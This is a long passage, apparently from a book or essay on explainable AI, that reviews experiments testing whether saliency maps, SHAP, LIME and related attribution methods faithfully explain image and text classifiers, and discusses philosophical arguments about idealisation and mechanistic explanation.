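Another approach is to build a dataset in which only one feature predicts the label. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned one of two labels to each photograph in a set of similar bird species, so the birds no longer predicted the label. They then altered every picture with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark, blurring a region or changing its brightness. Any network that classified new pictures well had to be using the alteration.

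The researchers trained 100 networks, and about 70 reached more than 95 per cent accuracy. For each of these, they measured the share of total attribution, ignoring signs, that fell in the region where the alteration could occur. Ideally the share would be close to 100 per cent, but none of the methods tested (plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently came close. SHAP did best, averaging 69 per cent in regions that covered 40 per cent of the picture.

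The methods were often better at showing that a watermark was present than that it was absent. When a network correctly returns "negative" because it finds no watermark, the map has to highlight an ordinary patch of background, so someone who saw only the map could easily miss the reason.

The target of 100 per cent is somewhat too strict. High accuracy shows that the verdict depends on the alteration, but the rest of the picture can still change the score slightly without moving it across the cut-off. A faithful attribution would therefore give some credit to pixels outside the alteration. This could explain a modest shortfall, but it seems less likely to explain the whole gap between 69 and 100 per cent, or the much poorer results of other methods.

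Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on beer reviews. They labelled reviews positive or negative at random, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in the positive ones and to "a" in the negative ones. Their network got over 97 per cent right, but only 8.6 per cent of its attention fell on these articles, which made up 7.9 per cent of the text. Attention weights therefore barely singled out the only words that predicted the label. This may be partly because the network mixes information from neighbouring words before it applies attention, so it could pick up an article's effect by attending to the next word.

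Planted features are useful for testing attributions only if the network has to use them. An earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), compared attributions between models for which the same feature should matter to different degrees, and concluded that certain methods are more likely to overrate unimportant features. Zhou and colleagues object that a network in such a test may be able to ignore a feature that predicts the label, because another feature predicts it equally well. They found this problem in a 2020 dataset of dogs and birds on matching backgrounds. A network trained on it could rely on either the animals or the backgrounds alone, so a correct map would not necessarily highlight the background.

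Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted causes differently. They retrained an ImageNet classifier with a few mislabelled pictures to teach it a trojan, a hidden rule that a certain trigger produces a certain wrong answer. A smiley emoji anywhere in a picture made the network answer "bullfrog" 95.8 per cent of the time. The other three patches worked 92 to 98 per cent of the time.

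They gave 16 attribution methods pictures that contained such a patch and measured how well each map matched the patch's outline. Most methods did little or no better than an edge detector. The test was easier than real debugging, because a developer looking for an unknown fault wouldn't have a picture with the trigger in it. But the scoring could also penalise a correct map. If the network recognised the smiley from its eyes alone, a map that highlighted only the eyes would match the full outline poorly.

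*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* proposes a way around this difficulty. The test takes a picture that contains a trigger and replaces the pixels where the map is brightest with those from the original picture. If the map highlights the pixels that caused the wrong verdict, replacing them should make that verdict disappear. The replacements are ordinary image content, so they introduce no grey squares.

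### Watermarks on cats and dogs

The earlier example of a network that labels a picture "horse" because of a watermark has a real counterpart. In 2019, as Clark, Oliveira and colleagues recount in *Feature salience* (2026), Lapuschkin and colleagues applied LRP to a network that distinguished horses from cars, and the map highlighted a watermark that was more common in one class than in the other. The case became a well-known demonstration that saliency maps can expose a network's shortcuts. Clark and colleagues asked whether the map would have highlighted the watermark anyway.

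They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the dataset:

- **Informative:** a pale, translucent watermark on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats.
- **Uninformative:** the same watermark on half the dogs and half the cats.
- **Absent:** no watermarks.

For each version, they trained networks from five random starting points on each of five divisions of the data. They measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen dog a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

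| Watermark in training | Tested with informative watermarks | Tested with uninformative watermarks | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Uninformative | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Absent | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first row shows that the networks trained with informative watermarks relied on them. Their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped predicting the class. The networks in the second row performed equally well in all three tests. A developer would want saliency maps to reveal this difference.

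Clark and colleagues then made maps of every test picture with and without the watermark. They used Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, two versions of LRP, and Deconvolution, an older relative of guided backpropagation. For each map they calculated

relative importance = (average |attribution| of the watermark's pixels) / (average |attribution| of all pixels).

Without a watermark, this number was about 1, so the area got no more than its share. With a watermark it was about 2, whichever way the network had learned. The next table shows how much of the variation in relative importance each factor accounts for (R², as a percentage):

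| Method | Watermark present in the picture or not | Informative or uninformative in training | All three kinds of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45 | 2 | 31 |
| Integrated Gradients | 64 | 2 | 11 |
| Gradient SHAP | 63 | 2 | 10 |
| LRP (ε version) | 67 | 3 | 8 |
| LRP (αβ version) | 54 | 3 | 15 |

The attributions depended far more on whether a watermark was present than on what the network had learned about it. An edge detector, which does not use the network at all, also gave the area more weight when it contained a watermark. The higher figures in the last column are little evidence that the attributions are faithful, because they come mostly from networks trained without watermarks, and the attributions for those networks gave the watermark the most importance.

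In the informative dataset, the watermark always appeared in the same place, so for networks trained on that dataset, an empty space there was good evidence for "cat". Yet for pictures without a watermark, the maps did not show that space as especially important. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that maps are bad at showing the importance of something missing.

Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions mainly reflect how much a structure stands out in the picture. Several features of the study affect how widely that conclusion applies.

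The figures of 2 and 3 per cent make the methods look slightly worse than they are, because they are shares of all the variation, including the large part that comes from switching the watermark on and off. For the networks trained with informative or uninformative watermarks, the watermark's presence accounts for 61 to 70 per cent of the variation, and the kind of training accounts for roughly 5 to 10 per cent of the rest. That difference is real but much too small for someone looking at one map to tell which kind of network produced it.

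Taking absolute values may matter more. Suppose a watermark has two pixels, with attributions of +1 and +1 in one network and +1 and −1 in another. The average absolute value is 1 in both cases, yet the watermark raises the first network's score by 2 and leaves the second's unchanged. A network that treats the watermark as a sign of a dog might likewise give it mostly positive values, while a network that ignores it overall might give it a mixture. This is a serious possibility because Adebayo and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients responded to random weights only when they kept the signs of the attributions. Their study is therefore stronger evidence against the widely used heat maps of absolute importance than against signed attributions.

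Some of the effect also comes from the baseline. Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP compared each picture with an input of zeros, which is black. Both methods multiply gradients by the difference from the baseline, which is large for a pale watermark. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the colour code reversed, so that zero meant white. The pictures looked the same and the networks performed equally well, but Gradient SHAP and the ε version of LRP now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. Integrated Gradients did too for networks that had seen watermarks in training. The study didn't use the same picture without the watermark as a baseline, though that is the natural choice for explaining why the watermark changes the picture's score.

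An attribution map can be correct about the model without meeting the standard that Clark and colleagues share with Haufe and colleagues, that a feature's importance should depend on whether it predicts the class. The networks trained without watermarks probably illustrate this. Their AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.85 when most dog images but few cat images had a watermark, which suggests that the unfamiliar mark lowered their "dog" scores. If so, a map that highlights the watermark would be faithful to these networks.

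The maps are harder to defend for the networks trained with uninformative watermarks, because those networks' performance hardly depended on the watermark. But the networks might have used the watermark's pixels to cancel its effect on the rest of the picture, as the disease model used age to correct blood pressure. One could settle the question by comparing each map with the change in score when the watermark is added to that picture. Even if every map were faithful in this sense, a developer who saw a highlighted watermark couldn't tell whether the network was using it as a shortcut or to make a harmless correction.

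A second experiment used 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles and changed the lightness of whole images. When lightness was informative in training, AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 once it stopped being informative. Regardless of training, four of the five methods gave more importance to the lightness values of bright pictures and less to those of dark ones. The fifth, deconvolution, gave both brightened and darkened pictures extra importance only for networks that had learned to use lightness, as one would hope. But it was no better than the others at identifying informative watermarks.

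The study tested only small networks with three convolutional layers, and it left out Grad-CAM, LIME and direct removal of the watermark. Its results may not apply to those methods or to transformers. They do apply to the kind of evidence that made the horse case famous, because Clark and colleagues used LRP with the same settings. A highlighted watermark is weak evidence of a shortcut if the map would probably have highlighted it even without one. The horse network may still have relied on its watermark. There was good reason to suspect this because watermarks were unevenly distributed between the classes, and editing the pictures can show whether it did.

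### Better results for some methods and models

In the tests with a smiley patch or a watermark, researchers applied off-the-shelf methods to ordinary networks. Other researchers have changed the method or the network, with some success.

*Masking* methods identify the parts of a picture that most affect the classifier's output when covered or kept. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) finds that such maps pass both ROAR and the weight-randomisation test. In ROAR, newly trained networks lost accuracy quickly as the masks removed more pixels. In the randomisation test, the masks changed as more layers had their weights randomised. The usual caution about ROAR applies, because masks tend to cover compact regions, and removing these lowers accuracy more than removing scattered pixels.

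How a network is trained can also affect how faithful its maps are. Most classifiers learn by adjusting their class probabilities directly. In contrastive learning, a network instead learns to place pictures of the same class close together in an internal space and pictures of different classes far apart. In *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026) trained networks both ways on two sets of photographs, then compared their maps from Grad-CAM and a related method that uses no gradients. The contrastive networks' maps tended to be more faithful and more compact, and they changed less when the picture changed slightly.

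But their maps differed less from one class to another, which makes them less useful for explaining why a network chose "husky" rather than "shih-tzu". Arrighi and colleagues also found no clear improvement in how well the maps matched the outlines of objects. This does not necessarily mean the maps are unfaithful, because a network may classify an object from its surroundings.

A third option is to build the attribution into the model. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes a transformer called HiT that produces its own saliency maps from image patches. Randomising its weights changed these maps a great deal, and the new pixel ranking had little in common with the old one. HiT passes this test, which guided backpropagation failed, but a method can pass it without finding the right patches.

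Zhou and colleagues tested built-in explanations against a known answer. They trained selector-and-predictor systems, the kind that Jacovi and Goldberg criticised, on the beer reviews where only "a" and "the" mattered. With one exception, the selectors chose these words almost perfectly, whereas the other network gave them only 8.6 per cent of its attention.

They then made the task harder by having the articles predict the label in only one half of each review and choosing them at random in the other half. The selectors still picked articles almost exclusively, but they included some from the random half and missed some from the informative half. One of the two kinds of selector did this much more than the other. A reader would wrongly conclude that the random articles helped decide the verdict. The design guarantees that the predictor sees only the selected words, but not that it uses all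 of them.

The next table lists the results for the most common methods. A dash means the table has no separate result for that method, though someone may have tested it.

| Method | Randomised weights | Remove and retrain | Planted features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Passes | Worse than random | Misses much of the planted feature |
| Guided backpropagation | Fails on standard tasks, passes on special ones | Worse than random | — |
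| Integrated Gradients | Passes only with signs | Worse than random | Highlights watermarks whether informative or not |
| SHAP versions | DeepLIFT version passes | Little effect until 70 per cent of pixels go | Best of five on birds; highlights watermarks whether informative or not |
| LRP | Does poorly | — | Highlights watermarks whether informative or not |
| Grad-CAM | Passes | Does well, perhaps because it is smooth | Misses much of the planted feature |
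| SmoothGrad | Passes the test with shuffled labels | Worse than random | Misses much of the planted feature |
| Squared SmoothGrad, VarGrad | — | Much better than random | — |

The entry for the DeepLIFT version of SHAP comes from *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021). The paper found that a method's attributions change when the model's weights are randomized if the method doesn't modify gradients during backpropagation.

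Grad-CAM has the best record overall, and it also did well in the breast MRI tests by Poolpol and colleagues. Its coarse maps can show roughly where in an image a network's evidence lies, but often not what that evidence is. SHAP's record depends heavily on the task. It did best on the altered bird images, but Bilodeau and colleagues found it close to guessing on questions about how a network responds to small changes. Developers therefore can't pick a method from the table and trust it on a new network. Zhou and colleagues suggest first training a network that must use a known feature and checking that the chosen method finds it. Clark and colleagues' results suggest adding a second network for which the same feature is useless, to check that the method can tell the two apart.

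### Do the maps help people?

A map might be of little use even if it is faithful, or help for the wrong reasons if it isn't. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) recruited 320 lay people and 11 experts to judge whether a classifier had labelled a picture correctly. Each lay participant saw the picture, the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a map from Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation, a masking method, while others saw the three most similar training pictures with the same label.

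One group saw a heat map from a separate program that finds the most eye-catching object in any picture. The program had no connection to the classifier, so its heat map couldn't explain the label.

| Shown in addition to the confidence | Correct on ImageNet (%) | Correct on dog breeds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
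| Unconnected heat map | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar pictures | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, the differences between the three kinds of heat map were small enough to be due to chance. Similar pictures helped more than Grad-CAM did. On dog breeds, people who saw Extremal Perturbation maps or similar pictures did significantly worse than people who saw only the model's confidence.

These averages include many difficult pictures, a third of which an attacker's program had altered to fool the classifier. When Nguyen and colleagues considered only natural ImageNet pictures and weighted them by how often each kind occurs, the heat maps looked more helpful. The classifier alone, with a cut-off on its confidence, was right 80.8 per cent of the time. People who saw only the confidence were right 84.8 per cent of the time, and people with heat maps up to 88.8 per cent. But the unconnected heat map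 was among those that helped. It may have helped by pointing out the object, which makes the label easier to check whatever the classifier used. This result illustrates Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that better decisions are no evidence of faithfulness.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared people's results with three automatic scores that measure how well a map matches a hand-drawn box around the object. The scores were poor predictors of how much a map helped people. The researchers dropped plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP after a pilot study because the maps were too noisy to be useful, so the experiment can't show how those methods compare.

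In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) avoided the problem of unfaithful maps by drawing an ideal one. Participants had machine learning experience and did one of two tasks. In the first, they chose which of two networks was more likely to classify a picture correctly. One network detected trains and buses. The other was meant to do the same, but its training data had cars, vans and trucks instead of trains and buses. In the second task, participants predicted whether blurring part of a picture would change a network's verdict.

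The ideal map followed simple rules, so that most pictures with the same answer had the same pattern of highlighting. Anyone who worked out the rules could read the answer from the map. Participants first studied 32 examples and then answered questions. These are the results when they saw maps throughout:

| Map | Choosing a network (% correct) | Predicting the effect of blurring (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
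| None | 67.8 | 56.9 |
| SmoothGrad | 48.9 | 63.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 66.7 | 58.3 |
| Ideal | 75.6 | 68.1 |

After Im and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, no type of map made a statistically significant difference compared with having no map. SmoothGrad came closest to a significant effect in the first task, where it seemed to make people less accurate. People with the ideal map scored 8 points higher than those without a map in one task and 11 points higher in the other, but the margin of error on each average was about 10 points. The study was too small to show that such maps don't help, but it does make a large benefit unlikely. Even with the ideal map, which was in effect an answer key, people got only about three quarters of the questions right, when far more might have been expected.

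Participants' written comments afterwards suggest why. In the first task, 42 per cent of those with ideal maps mentioned that one network responded to cars or other vehicles, compared with 17 per cent of those without maps. Participants who noticed this didn't always use it to answer the questions. In the blurring task, the maps seemed to hinder participants. The most useful pattern was that if a network had found no train or bus, blurring didn't change its verdict. Of the participants without maps, 83 per cent described this pattern, compared with 33 per cent of those with ideal maps and 13 per cent of those with real ones. Im and colleagues think that people with a map for every picture may have concentrated on reading each one and missed what the pictures had in common.

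## When a simplified account still explains

Heating a gas in a sealed container raises its pressure. Physicists explain this with the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure to its volume, temperature and quantity. The law treats the molecules as if they took up no space and never attracted one another. No real gas is like that, yet the law still seems to explain the rise in pressure. Philosophers call such a deliberate distortion an idealisation. The best defence of attributions is that they are idealisations too, so their inaccuracy alone doesn't stop them from explaining a verdict.

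### Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong

The defence is a reply to a well-known attack by Rudin (2018), who argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong". She uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates most of what the original does. If the simpler model matched the original on every input, nobody would need the original, so as long as people do need it, the explanation must be wrong about some inputs. If explanations are wrong 10 per cent of the time, a person who receives one can't tell whether hers is wrong.

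This is a good argument about imitations, but there are other ways to explain a verdict. "x₁ = 1 was enough for a yes" is shorter than the formula of the "either" network and entirely true, because leaving something out is different from getting it wrong. Attributions are more exposed to the argument. *SHLIME* (2025) writes LIME and SHAP in the same form,

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φₙz′ₙ,

where z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. Read this way, an attribution predicts the score for every combination of present and absent features, and some of those predictions can be false.

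Rudin also objects that an imitation can give the right outputs while using the wrong features. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, an American tool that predicts reoffending. Because their model used race, they concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS may be a non-linear function of age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race, and may not use race itself. She would call such imitations "summaries of predictions". For high-stakes decisions, she would replace opaque models with ones that people can read. One such model, made of three rules about age and past crimes, predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS does.

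That is sound advice for an institution choosing a model, at least where a simple one is accurate enough, but it doesn't help a person who has already received a verdict from an opaque model.

### Fleisher's reply

Babic and Cohen (2023) put a similar complaint more sharply, and call explanation algorithms "insincere-by-design". Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, sets out what he considers the best version of the objection:

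1. The explanation model doesn't compute the same function as the original model.
2. It is imperfectly faithful to the original model.
3. An explanation model with both of these faults probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding.
4. Therefore, such explanations don't provide a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises. LIME approximates a network with a weighted sum, which isn't what the network computes, and the sum sometimes gives a different answer. He rejects the third premise because the ideal gas law has the same two faults and still improves a student's understanding of gases. The law misdescribes how molecules behave, and its predictions fail under some conditions. His other example is a model of why vampire bats share blood with bats that failed to feed. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, but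 it still shows how returning favours can benefit bats in the long run.

These examples refute the third premise as a general rule, but a bad theory also has both faults, so Fleisher has to show that LIME is more like the gas law. He points to three signs of a good idealisation:

- **Simplification.** The model is simple enough to understand, like LIME's short weighted sum.
- **Flagging.** The model sets a factor to zero to show that it is negligible. LIME does this when it greys out parts of a picture.
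- **Focus.** The model ignores some real influences so that people can see the pattern they care about. LIME concentrates on inputs similar to the actual one, and a loan applicant is more likely to be able to make small changes than large ones.

The method that attributes the verdict entirely to an applicant's surname shows all three signs, because it produces a single non-zero number, sets every other feature to zero and focuses on one thing. Fleisher answers that the signs count only if the model is also empirically adequate and predicts well. But then the defence depends on how accurate attributions are, and the experiments on that gave mixed results. Fleisher admits that LIME and SHAP can identify different features as most important, and that successful uses may be rare at present. He concludes only that nothing in principle prevents such methods from providing understanding, and his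 argument supports that.

On the third sign, Fleisher also concedes that LIME can treat a feature as unimportant even though a large enough change to it would alter the verdict. He thinks this is acceptable because people mostly want to know about small changes. But LIME removes whole words and patches, which aren't small changes.

The bat model also leaves out real influences. Those omissions don't matter when the question is how sharing could have evolved, but the model wouldn't explain why one bat fed another on a particular night. A question about a single verdict is more like the second question, so it calls for a stricter standard.

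### Sullivan's test

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that falsehood alone isn't the problem, and asks what separates a sound idealisation from a deceptive one. Her example of a failure is a 2021 nitrogen pollution model by RIVM, the Dutch health institute. To save computation, RIVM assumed that nitrogen from roads travelled only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. It later removed the assumption because it put too much blame on farms. Like an attribution, the model divided responsibility between sources, and the false assumption changed their shares.

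Sullivan takes her standard from the philosopher Michael Strevens, who holds that an idealisation may distort only the factors that make no difference to what it explains. The gas law meets this standard at low pressure and high temperature. Physicists can check this by adding terms to the law that describe molecular interactions more and more accurately. The extra terms contribute almost nothing under those conditions, but they matter at high pressure, where physicists need a different law.

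She suggests three ways to apply the standard to an explanation method:

- **Map:** the explanation model gives the same output as the original model for every input.
- **Elimination:** the verdict stays the same after the removal of any combination of features that the explanation treats as irrelevant.
- **Probability:** one of these rules holds with a probability above some threshold.

Sullivan thinks LIME and SHAP fail. She cites a comparison in which the best method agreed with the original model only about 85 per cent of the time, and LIME often did worse. She knows of no experiment that tests elimination directly, but Slack and colleagues got LIME and SHAP to produce explanations that hid the most important feature. Sullivan adds that physicists know where the gas law is false, whereas a loan applicant does not know which parts of an explanation to take literally.

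The last point is convincing, and it weakens Fleisher's argument about flagging. Someone who sees a greyed-out region can't tell whether it had no effect, a small effect or an effect that the method missed. The other evidence is less decisive. Agreement on every input is a harsh test for LIME, which is meant to imitate a model only near one input. The attacks by Slack and colleagues show what can happen when somebody sets out to deceive, which may be rare. DeYoung and colleagues' sufficiency gap comes close to testing elimination, though it removes all the unnamed features at once instead of trying every combination. The evidence shows that LIME and SHAP can fail Sullivan's test, but not how often they do.

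Elimination is also too weak on its own. The attribution (0.5, 0.5) marks neither feature as irrelevant, so there is nothing to remove, and it passes automatically for the two small networks. The map rule does better because it rejects the attribution for wrongly implying that "either" would return "no" with one feature missing. If the cut-off were 0.4 rather than 0.5, the attribution would be wrong about "both" instead. Sullivan suggests that an explanation may have to satisfy both rules, and this example supports her suggestion.

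### How much distortion a verdict can bear

Strevens's standard suggests that an attribution may distort whatever makes no difference to the verdict under the changes a person is asking about, but must be right about whatever does.

The most favourable case is a linear model, where there is no distortion. Suppose the score is 2x₁ − x₂ + 1 and the verdict is "yes" above 0.5. At (1, 1) the score is 2, and at the baseline (0, 0) it is 1. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give the attribution (2, −1), which correctly predicts the effect of removing either feature or both:

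| Removed | Predicted drop in score | Actual drop | New score and verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 2 | 0, no |
| x₂ | −1 | −1 | 3, yes |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1, yes |

Even here, a person needs to know the score and the cut-off as well as the attribution's two numbers to work out that removing x₁ changes the verdict and removing both features doesn't.

To see what goes wrong in other models, we can split the change in score into three parts: the effect a₁ of adding x₁ alone to the baseline, the effect a₂ of adding x₂ alone, and the interaction a₁₂, which is the effect of adding both minus the sum of a₁ and a₂. With two features, each feature's Shapley value is its own effect plus half the interaction.

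| Model | a₁ | a₂ | a₁₂ | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ − x₂ + 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | (2, −1) |
| "Either" | 1 | 1 | −1 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| "Both" | 0 | 0 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |

In "either", the interaction is negative because the second input adds nothing once the first is present. In "both", the interaction produces the whole score. The interaction determines whether losing one input changes the verdict, but it isn't visible in the Shapley values because they combine it with the inputs' separate effects. Physicists can ignore the extra terms in the gas law when those terms are close to zero, but in these two networks the interaction is as large as the entire change in score.

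A smaller interaction can be harmless. Suppose we add c × x₁x₂ to the linear model, so that the interaction equals c:

| c | Attribution | Predicted score without x₁ | Actual score without x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, −1) | 0, no | 0, no |
| 0.2 | (2.1, −0.9) | 0.1, no | 0, no |
| 2 | (3, 0) | 1, yes | 0, no |

The attribution for c = 0.2 is a good idealisation. It slightly mispredicts the score when we remove one feature, but it predicts the correct verdict whichever features we remove. The error in the predicted score is c/2, so with a cut-off of 0.5, the predicted verdict without x₁ becomes wrong once c exceeds 1. When c is 2, x₂ has an attribution of zero, although removing it would lower the score from 4 to 3. Whether an attribution is accurate enough therefore depends on the size of the interactions and on how close the predicted score is to the cut-off.

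Curvature in a single feature causes a different problem. The model 2x₁² − x₂ + 1 also has the attribution (2, −1), which still correctly gives the effect of removing x₁, x₂ or both. But halving x₁ lowers the score by 1.5, not by 1, which is half of x₁'s attribution. The attribution is therefore a sound idealisation for someone asking about removing features but not for someone asking about changing them by degrees. Conditional Shapley values can mislead people even about a linear model, as they did in the disease example, because they share credit between correlated features.

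LIME offers a rough check for non-linearity. Sarpong and Commey note that different ways of weighting the altered inputs generally lead to different attributions. But if the score is exactly a weighted sum of LIME's on/off switches, and the fit has no penalty for complexity, the fit is perfect under any weighting. So if the attributions shift noticeably when a developer changes the weighting, the model isn't linear over the inputs LIME tried.

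Attributions are most reliable for linear models, which people can already understand by reading the weights. Attributions can still be useful for a complicated network that is close to linear over the inputs that matter, but someone has to show that the network is close to linear there.

### Several simplified models at once

Several simplified models together might pass the test even if no single one does. Sullivan suggests using LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations as a set, because each captures something the others miss. Chemists similarly use two models of chemical bonds that make incompatible assumptions.

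For the two small networks, a reader who has the single-feature removal effects, the Shapley values and the actual score can work out the score for all four combinations of present and absent inputs. The removal effects are (0, 0) for "either" and (1, 1) for "both", and the Shapley values add up to the effect of removing both inputs, which is 1 in each case. This works only if the reader knows what each list measures. If she averaged the two lists for "either", she would get (0.25, 0.25), which is wrong for every removal.

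With three or more features, these two methods no longer cover every combination. Sullivan also points out that nobody has a rule for weighing explanations that conflict, and that several explanations at once can confuse people. She thinks the approach may suit only engineers who are checking a model.

### Different explanations for different questions

Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, defends a more general version of this idea. People want several kinds of explanation from AI systems, and none of them can replace the others. Yao distinguishes four:

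- **Diagnostic** explanations identify what inside a model led to a particular output.
- **Expectation** explanations describe how the model behaves in general.
- **Explication** explanations make an output understandable to a particular person.
- **Role** explanations justify using the model in its social setting.

Yao classes saliency maps, LIME and Shapley values as diagnostic tools and compares them to an aeroplane's flight recorder. After a crash, the recorder helps investigators form hypotheses about what went wrong, but a full explanation may also have to cover the pilots, the maintenance crews and the regulations. Yao recommends calling these methods "AI Model Diagnostics" so that people don't give them too much authority.

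The new name would help, but even "diagnostic" slightly overstates what a saliency map does. Yao defines diagnostic explanations by the mechanisms they identify within a model, while a saliency map identifies parts of the input. Pluralism means that an attribution needn't answer every question, but it still has to be right about the one it is supposed to answer. An attribution that was the same for two different causes of a verdict wouldn't help us tell which one was responsible.

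There are some questions that no attribution can answer. A rejected loan applicant may want reasons of the kind a loan officer would have. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) argues that such explanations assume a decision-maker with recognisable concerns and beliefs, which an opaque model doesn't have, and that the output of explanation methods is better treated as causal. A scientist may want to know how a disease works. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly accurate model can't establish that, because neither accuracy nor faithfulness shows whether the model works in the same way as the disease. With outside evidence, the explanation can at most support a hypothesis worth testing.

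### Is "where" part of "why"?

The most natural use of a saliency map is to show where in a picture the model looked. Rudin accepts that maps can show this, but objects that it doesn't tell anyone what the model is doing with that part of the image. In her example, the maps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" in one photograph of a dog look essentially the same, so they can't explain why the model chose one label rather than the other.

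Knowing where a network looks can help explain its verdict, depending on what "looking" means. If it means that replacing the dog's face would change the verdict and replacing the background wouldn't, then a true account of where the network looks is already part of an explanation, because it identifies something the verdict depends on. Similarly, a mechanic who traces a noise to the gearbox has begun to explain it before finding the worn part. Fleisher describes a classifier that, as LIME revealed, used the snow in pictures to tell wolves from huskies. A developer who learned this could predict that the classifier would fail on wolves photographed without snow. But LIME only highlighted a region. A person had to recognise the region as snow, and the classifier might have been responding to its brightness.

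A map can also be wrong about which parts of the input the network used, as the watermark experiments suggested. Even a correct map is the same for "either" and "both" at (1, 1), so it doesn't show whether one input would have been enough.

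## What a mechanistic account must provide

Researchers fooled CLIP, an image model trained to match pictures with text from the internet, by sticking a written label on an object. CLIP classified an apple labeled "phone" as a phone. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook point out that highlighting the label doesn't explain why the model relied on it and not on the apple. When the researchers looked inside CLIP, they found neurons that respond to both images and text, which made it easy to explain the mistake and predict others like it.

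They had found part of a mechanism. Philosophers have spent decades working out what a description of a mechanism must contain, mostly using examples from physics and biology.

### From causal processes to parts and activities

Wesley Salmon held that we explain an event by showing how it fits into the causal structure of the world. This requires distinguishing causal processes from things that only look like them. A pulse of light and a rolling billiard ball are causal processes, but a shadow moving across a wall is not. *Causality without Counterfactuals* discusses a version of the theory in which a causal process can transmit a mark, a change that a single local interaction makes and that then persists without further intervention. A scratch on a billiard ball travels with the ball, but a bump in the wall distorts a shadow only while the shadow passes over it.

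In *Causality and Explanation*, Salmon stopped defining causal processes by marks and instead used conserved quantities, such as energy, momentum and electric charge. But a computer chip transmits electric charge whether the verdict is "husky" or "shih-tzu". In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) similarly object that Salmon's analysis may cover some basic interactions in physics but leaves out most of what biologists know about how one thing produces another.

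"Thinking about Mechanisms" (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. When one nerve cell signals to another, for example, it releases molecules that drift across a gap, bind to receptors and change the second cell's voltage. The molecules and receptors are entities, and releasing, drifting and binding are activities. If we draw the mechanism as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and the explanation is incomplete wherever nobody can say what that activity is.

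A mechanistic description has to stop at some level of detail, and Machamer and colleagues think that researchers in each field stop at components they consider unproblematic. Molecular biologists rarely go down to quantum physics. An analysis of a neural network can likewise stop at the arithmetic of its units and leave out the transistors. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, calls such analyses "mechanism sketches" because they omit the hardware. That omission matters when explaining why a phone took a minute to answer, but not when explaining why the model answered "husky", since the same arithmetic on another chip would give the same verdict.

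### Reproducing a behaviour without explaining it

In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the action potential, the brief electrical pulse that travels along a nerve cell. The equations predict the pulse's shape, threshold and speed, but Hodgkin and Huxley denied having explained how the cell's membrane lets sodium and potassium through. One expression in the equations, m³h, fitted a possible mechanism in which three particles must move into place and a fourth must stay out of the way. But they thought equations of a very different form would probably have predicted the pulse equally well.

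Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, thinks Hodgkin and Huxley were right to be cautious about treating their model of the action potential as an explanation. A model can match every input to the correct output without describing what happens in between. It can also describe a mechanism that could have produced the behaviour but didn't. For instance, two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, but most people don't multiply that way. On Craver's view, biologists could explain the action potential only after they found the proteins that open and close channels in the membrane and learned how those proteins work.

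Craver uses "sketch" for a description that falls between a black box and a complete account, covering some of the mechanism but leaving gaps. Acknowledged gaps are harmless, but "filler terms" such as "encode", "process" and "represent" can make a gap look like a step. For example, "The network processes the fur texture and returns 'husky'" has the form of a mechanism, but "processes" could refer to almost any operation.

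### One function, two mechanisms

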